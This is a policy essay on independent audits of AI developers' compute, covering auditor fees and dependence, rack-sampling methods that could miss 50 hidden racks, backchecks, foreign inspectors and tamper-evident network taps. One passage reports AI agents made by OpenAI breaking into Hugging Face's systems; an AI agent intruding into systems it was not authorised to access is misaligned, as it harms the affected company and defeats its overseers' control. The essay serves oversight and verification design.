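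In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether a developer follows its published plan for preventing catastrophes and obeys related disclosure rules. The developer may pay the auditor if the fee does not depend on the result and neither has a financial interest in the other (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The client can therefore still pay the auditor, as under the CDM, but cannot offer the kind of success fee that at least one CDM verifier accepted.

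The Illinois law depends on a count of compute. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is earlier than the one the governor signed, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires the audit report to include an assessment of the developer's internal controls, among other things, but not a compute count. A developer that wrongly puts itself below the threshold would not have to hire an auditor, so the mistake might go unnoticed.

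California has created a registry of AI auditors and a framework for private organizations that assess AI models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Virginia's legislature has asked a state commission to recommend how to license such auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the auditors' job as checking developers' safety protocols and legal compliance.

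US export rules come closer to an outside check on hardware. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), a qualified laboratory must review every shipment of certain advanced chips to China before it leaves the United States. The laboratory confirms the chips' "technical capabilities and functions" but does not count chips in a data center. Another rule, in force since November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant compute to Chinese companies. Exporters must also report some sales that do not need a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A future compute auditor could use these licences and reports.

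Safety evaluations and compute audits can give opposite results. A developer could train a harmless model in an undeclared data center, or a dangerous one in a data center where it has declared every chip.

### Five clients and three auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, discuss safety and security audits, but their concerns about payment apply to compute audits too. They don't want an audit firm to depend on any one client for a large share of its income. Other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few leading AI companies.

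Suppose five AI firms share three auditors and all pay the same fee. The average client then supplies 60% of its auditor's income from compute audits. For example, if two auditors have two clients each and the third has one, four clients supply 50% of their auditor's income and the fifth supplies 100%. For each client to supply only 10%, each auditor would need ten clients, which would require 30 firms in total.

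Having more auditors would make each one more dependent on its clients. With five auditors for the five firms, each would probably depend on a single client. Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors, partly to bring in more expertise, but a larger pool would reduce dependence only if the number of clients grew even faster or the auditors had other work.

The main argument for accreditation, that a verifier has too much other business to risk it for one client, is weaker when the verifier depends on a few clients. In the incentive model above, strictness raised the chance of losing a client by 40 percentage points. If detection would end its business, a verifier with 100 equal clients loses money on a lenient opinion once the chance of detection exceeds 0.4%, while an auditor with two equal clients loses money only once that chance exceeds 20%.

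The small number of auditors also makes it harder for a client to find a more lenient one, since it has only two others to choose from and both may be just as strict. If strictness raised the chance of losing the client by only 4 points, the 20% would fall to 2%. But a government might hesitate to suspend one of only three auditors, since the other two would have to take over its clients. The CDM's accreditation panel was more comfortable with suspensions once there were more verifiers.

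A large accounting firm would depend less on any one AI client. If compute audits brought in a sixth of its income, the average client would account for 10% of its total income rather than 60%. But the AI firm might also buy tax advice or other audits from it, and could threaten to take that business elsewhere too. Any limit on income from one client should therefore count all the fees that the client and its related companies pay.

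Compute audits may also be easier to staff than safety audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier AI safety at specialized evaluators. Counting racks and checking serial numbers is mostly work for data-center engineers and accountants, who are far more numerous. The auditor would need AI specialists mainly to judge what the chips had been computing.

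Auditors of AI compute could also end up reviewing their own work, for example if an audit company built a firm's system for logging chip activity and later had to judge whether the logs were reliable. The EU bars verifiers from checking a plant's emissions after advising on its monitoring, and that rule would be easy to adapt. Brundage and colleagues also want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting. But some of the people who best understand a firm's logs will have worked there recently.

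Many AI experts also own shares in AI companies. This gives them a more direct stake than the hope of earning next year's fee, because their shares may rise in value if the firm secretly trains a better model. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the firm they audit, but would only require other team members to disclose theirs, because excluding every shareholder could leave too few qualified people. Former employees of private companies may also be unable to sell their shares quickly.

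### Access on the client's terms

AI firms control what outsiders can see. Brundage and colleagues explain that safety evaluators need a developer's cooperation to test its future models, so they may be reluctant to publish findings that would annoy it. Evaluators can face this pressure even when the developer doesn't pay them.

One recent investigation shows how narrow an outside investigator's access can be. After AI agents made by OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The researchers could look into only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. These limits don't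 suggest that the researchers were lenient, but even a strict investigator can find only what the firm makes available.

A compute auditor could face similar limits. Because a firm's claims about its compute use are technically difficult to check, Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors will often have to take them on trust, except in the most demanding audits.

Secrecy also makes it harder to check the auditor. The engrossed Illinois bill lets a developer stop its auditor from taking notes or removing documents, and redact the report before publishing it. Accreditation bodies in the EU learn a lot from reading verifiers' files, but an AI auditor's files would be of little use if they contained no notes.

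Firms have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed plan of a data center could help a thief or a saboteur, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the center's location or capacity could reveal strategic information. A reasonable compromise would let auditors take notes, but the notes would stay in a locked room at the site, where an accreditor could read them without the firm's permission.

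### A government may want the same answer

If the government hired the auditors, a firm could no longer replace a strict auditor. But under an international limit on compute, the government may want a low reported total as much as the firm does, since undeclared chips would give the country an advantage over its rivals. Chinese provinces were in a similar position when they hired verifiers for local power companies.

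In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which a government colludes with all its domestic companies. In that case, paying auditors from a pool run by that government would not protect other countries. A government that feared its own firms' AI would want accurate figures, but its rivals could not be sure of its motives.

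The direction of cheating could also change after the first year. If the agreement capped each country at the total in its first declaration, governments would want to report a high total that year and low totals afterwards. Firms in Beijing had the same incentives when their 2012 emissions determined their free allowances. An auditor should therefore check for declared chips that do not exist in the first year and for undeclared chips in later years.

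### Who could pay instead

Brundage and colleagues think banning fees that depend on the result is not enough, because auditors may still expect a favourable report to bring them more work. They suggest that funding for audits could come from insurers, a pool run by regulators, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, or an industry-wide levy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also warns that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they evaluate.

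Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but they do not recommend any one payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They call for urgent research and for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Their caution seems right, since even the Gujarat experiment changed the fee, the choice of auditor and the checks at the same time.

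Insurers are better suited to safety audits than to compute audits. An insurer that covers accidents involving AI wants to know whether a model is dangerous, because it may have to pay for the damage. It loses no money when a firm hides 50 server racks, unless they contribute to an accident. Two of the paper's many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit if insurers paid for audits. According to the paper, its authors do not necessarily endorse all its claims.

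A levy could work if governments collected it from the manufacturer on each chip sale. At $10 a chip, it would raise $720,000 from the hall's 72,000 chips. Hiding a chip later would save a firm nothing, and the payments would create an outside record of how many chips each firm had bought. If firms instead paid the levy on the chips they declared, they would have another small reason to hide some.

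Under an international agreement, member countries could pay fixed shares into a common fund, and a joint body could assign the auditors. That body might have the same problem as the CDM Executive Board, with members who also work for their governments, but it would still be harder for one country to control than a national pool.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades the independence of audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three criteria: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit, and how hard the evidence is to fake. An outside auditor whom the client pays gets a 2 for control, while one whom someone else appoints and pays can get a 3. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so paying auditors from a common fund would not improve a compute audit's overall grade if the auditor still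 relied on logs that the firm could alter.

### Fifty hidden racks

Suppose the firm declares only 950 of the 1,000 racks in its hall. The 50 hidden racks hold 3,600 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the hidden chips could reach the 10²⁶ operations in the Illinois bill in less than 11 months.

An auditor who picks 50 racks at random from the floor has a more than 92% chance of finding at least one that is not on the firm's list. Picking racks from the list instead would never reveal the hidden ones, even if the auditor checked all 950 racks on it. The auditor could miss them despite being completely honest and having a file in which every record is correct.

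A lenient auditor could easily please the client by sampling racks from the list instead of the floor. This looks like ordinary practice, takes less time and doesn't require anyone to write down a false number. The agreement should therefore specify how auditors choose racks. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a similar safeguard, in which each important record states what the auditor sampled from, what was left out and whether the check was completed. They give the example of a web page record that is tamper-proof but cuts off partway through, so it is evidence about only part of the page.

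A good audit would also sample racks from the list and try to locate them. This can reveal the opposite fraud, where a firm exaggerates its capacity by listing, for example, 50 racks that do not exist.

Sampling from the floor has limits too. If five racks were hidden, a sample of 50 would have about a 23% chance of including one, and no chance of finding racks in another building. A firm could also claim that the extra cabinets hold storage equipment, so the auditor needs the right to open them. Sales records would help with all three problems. If the manufacturer delivered 72,000 chips and the firm declares 68,400, the firm has to explain where the other 3,600 are. Sales records would not reveal smuggled chips, which would be missing from both figures.

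In AI audits, too, more evidence may not reveal a deception if it is the wrong kind. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits in which a developer sometimes replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different question. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive for how well the auditor detected this. When the task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently, the number of questions and the auditor's own computing power mattered more. The comparison with racks is loose, but in both cases an auditor who suspects deception needs evidence beyond what the client has chosen to show.

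Backchecks suit chips because a second team can recount a hall the following week. The engineers in Gujarat repeated 20% of the auditors' readings. If a second team recounted 20% of halls by sampling 50 racks from the floor of each, an auditor who had ignored the hidden racks in one hall would have about a 19% chance of being caught. That is slightly below the 20% at which leniency stops being profitable for an auditor with two clients. Recounting half the halls would raise the chance to about 46%. Rechecking half the sites would be expensive in a market with thousands of small plants, but may be affordable with a few very large data centers.

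Universities could supply the engineers for the second team, which should not come from a rival auditor. Colleges did this in Gujarat, but AI firms might object to letting more outsiders into their data centers.

### Rotation and foreign inspectors

Rotating auditing companies would be less useful in such a small market. If three companies took turns, each could expect to have the same client again soon, so it would have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Each change would also give a new group of people access to the client's secrets. Rotating only the lead auditor, as the EU does, would expose those secrets to fewer new people.

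Random assignment should still help. But with only three auditors, the firm has a one-in-three chance of getting the same auditor again, so each auditor may hope to build a relationship with the firm. The assigning body would also need to exclude auditors that own shares in the firm or have recently consulted for it, and in some years that could leave nobody to assign.

Neither assignment nor a national pool deals with a government that wants a low total, but foreign inspectors could help. Each country could send and pay its own inspectors, who would visit the hall together with local ones. The local inspectors might prefer to overlook the 50 racks and the foreign ones might be eager to find them, but both can open the same cabinet and see what is inside. This should work better for counting chips than for judging a training run, which leaves more room for interpretation. In the experiment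 with the collision lawsuit, people on opposite sides read the same papers and reached very different conclusions.

Foreign inspectors have their own conflict of interest, because their government may want the firm's secrets. Cankaya assumes that the government would try to steal them, and suggests inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects some countries to see verification as an intrusion into their domestic affairs. But without foreign or joint inspectors, other countries would rely on auditors whom a rival government could influence.

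### Could devices replace honest auditors?

Some researchers hope to build technical checks that depend much less on the auditor's honesty. If devices in a data center recorded what the chips did, and nobody could alter the records unnoticed, an auditor would have little room to be lenient. The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds hardware checks particularly attractive where the parties cannot agree on an auditor they all trust.

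Cankaya's proposed system starts with network taps, simple devices that copy the data moving through a data center's cables. For each piece of data, a tap sends the other country a hash, a short code that no longer matches if someone changes the data later. The firm keeps the data. The other country then picks some of the hashes at random, and the firm has to enter the matching data into a sealed computing facility. The facility repeats the computation and reports only the answer to a question both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the firm used an approved model.

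Random checks can be powerful in such a system because computers can do so many of them. If one computing job in 10,000 breaks the rules, a random sample of 30,000 jobs has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. A human auditor could not repeat 30,000 jobs, and a client could not get the sealed facility to accept a different answer by offering more work.

Baker and colleagues describe other options, such as security features inside the chips and sensors that measure their power use. They think several independent checks could eventually give countries confidence in each other's compliance. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly conclude that countries cannot yet verify rules on data-center computing, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Verification would require new monitoring devices and a data center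 that both sides had inspected and trusted.

The technology is not ready, however. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert views on hardware checks between countries range from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Cankaya's system would use existing components, but the design is still a draft, and Cankaya is asking engineers and security experts to find mistakes in it.

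Even a working system would need people to check that every cable passes through a tap and that nobody has swapped a device for a fake. Cankaya therefore includes continuous monitoring of who enters the data center and inspections of randomly chosen parts. A guard or inspector paid by the firm could deliberately ignore a violation, which might be easier to hide than a false audit report.

People would also have to interpret the alarms. A hash may fail to match because the firm cheated, the software had a bug or a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even one false alarm per million would mean several investigations every day. The firm will usually say that the equipment malfunctioned, and will usually be right. An investigator who depends on the firm for future work could easily become too quick to accept that explanation. Cankaya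 wants extensive testing to identify the common false alarms, and an agreed procedure for demanding more information until the two sides know the cause.

Taps can't monitor undeclared data centers, so countries would have to look for them with satellite images, intelligence work and reports from insiders. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could begin with relatively little preparation, although their success would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal they were. A firm that hid 50 racks would need technicians to install, cool and repair them. Unlike a paid auditor, a technician could report the racks without worrying about next year's audit contract, but would need protection from a government that wanted the racks to stay hidden.
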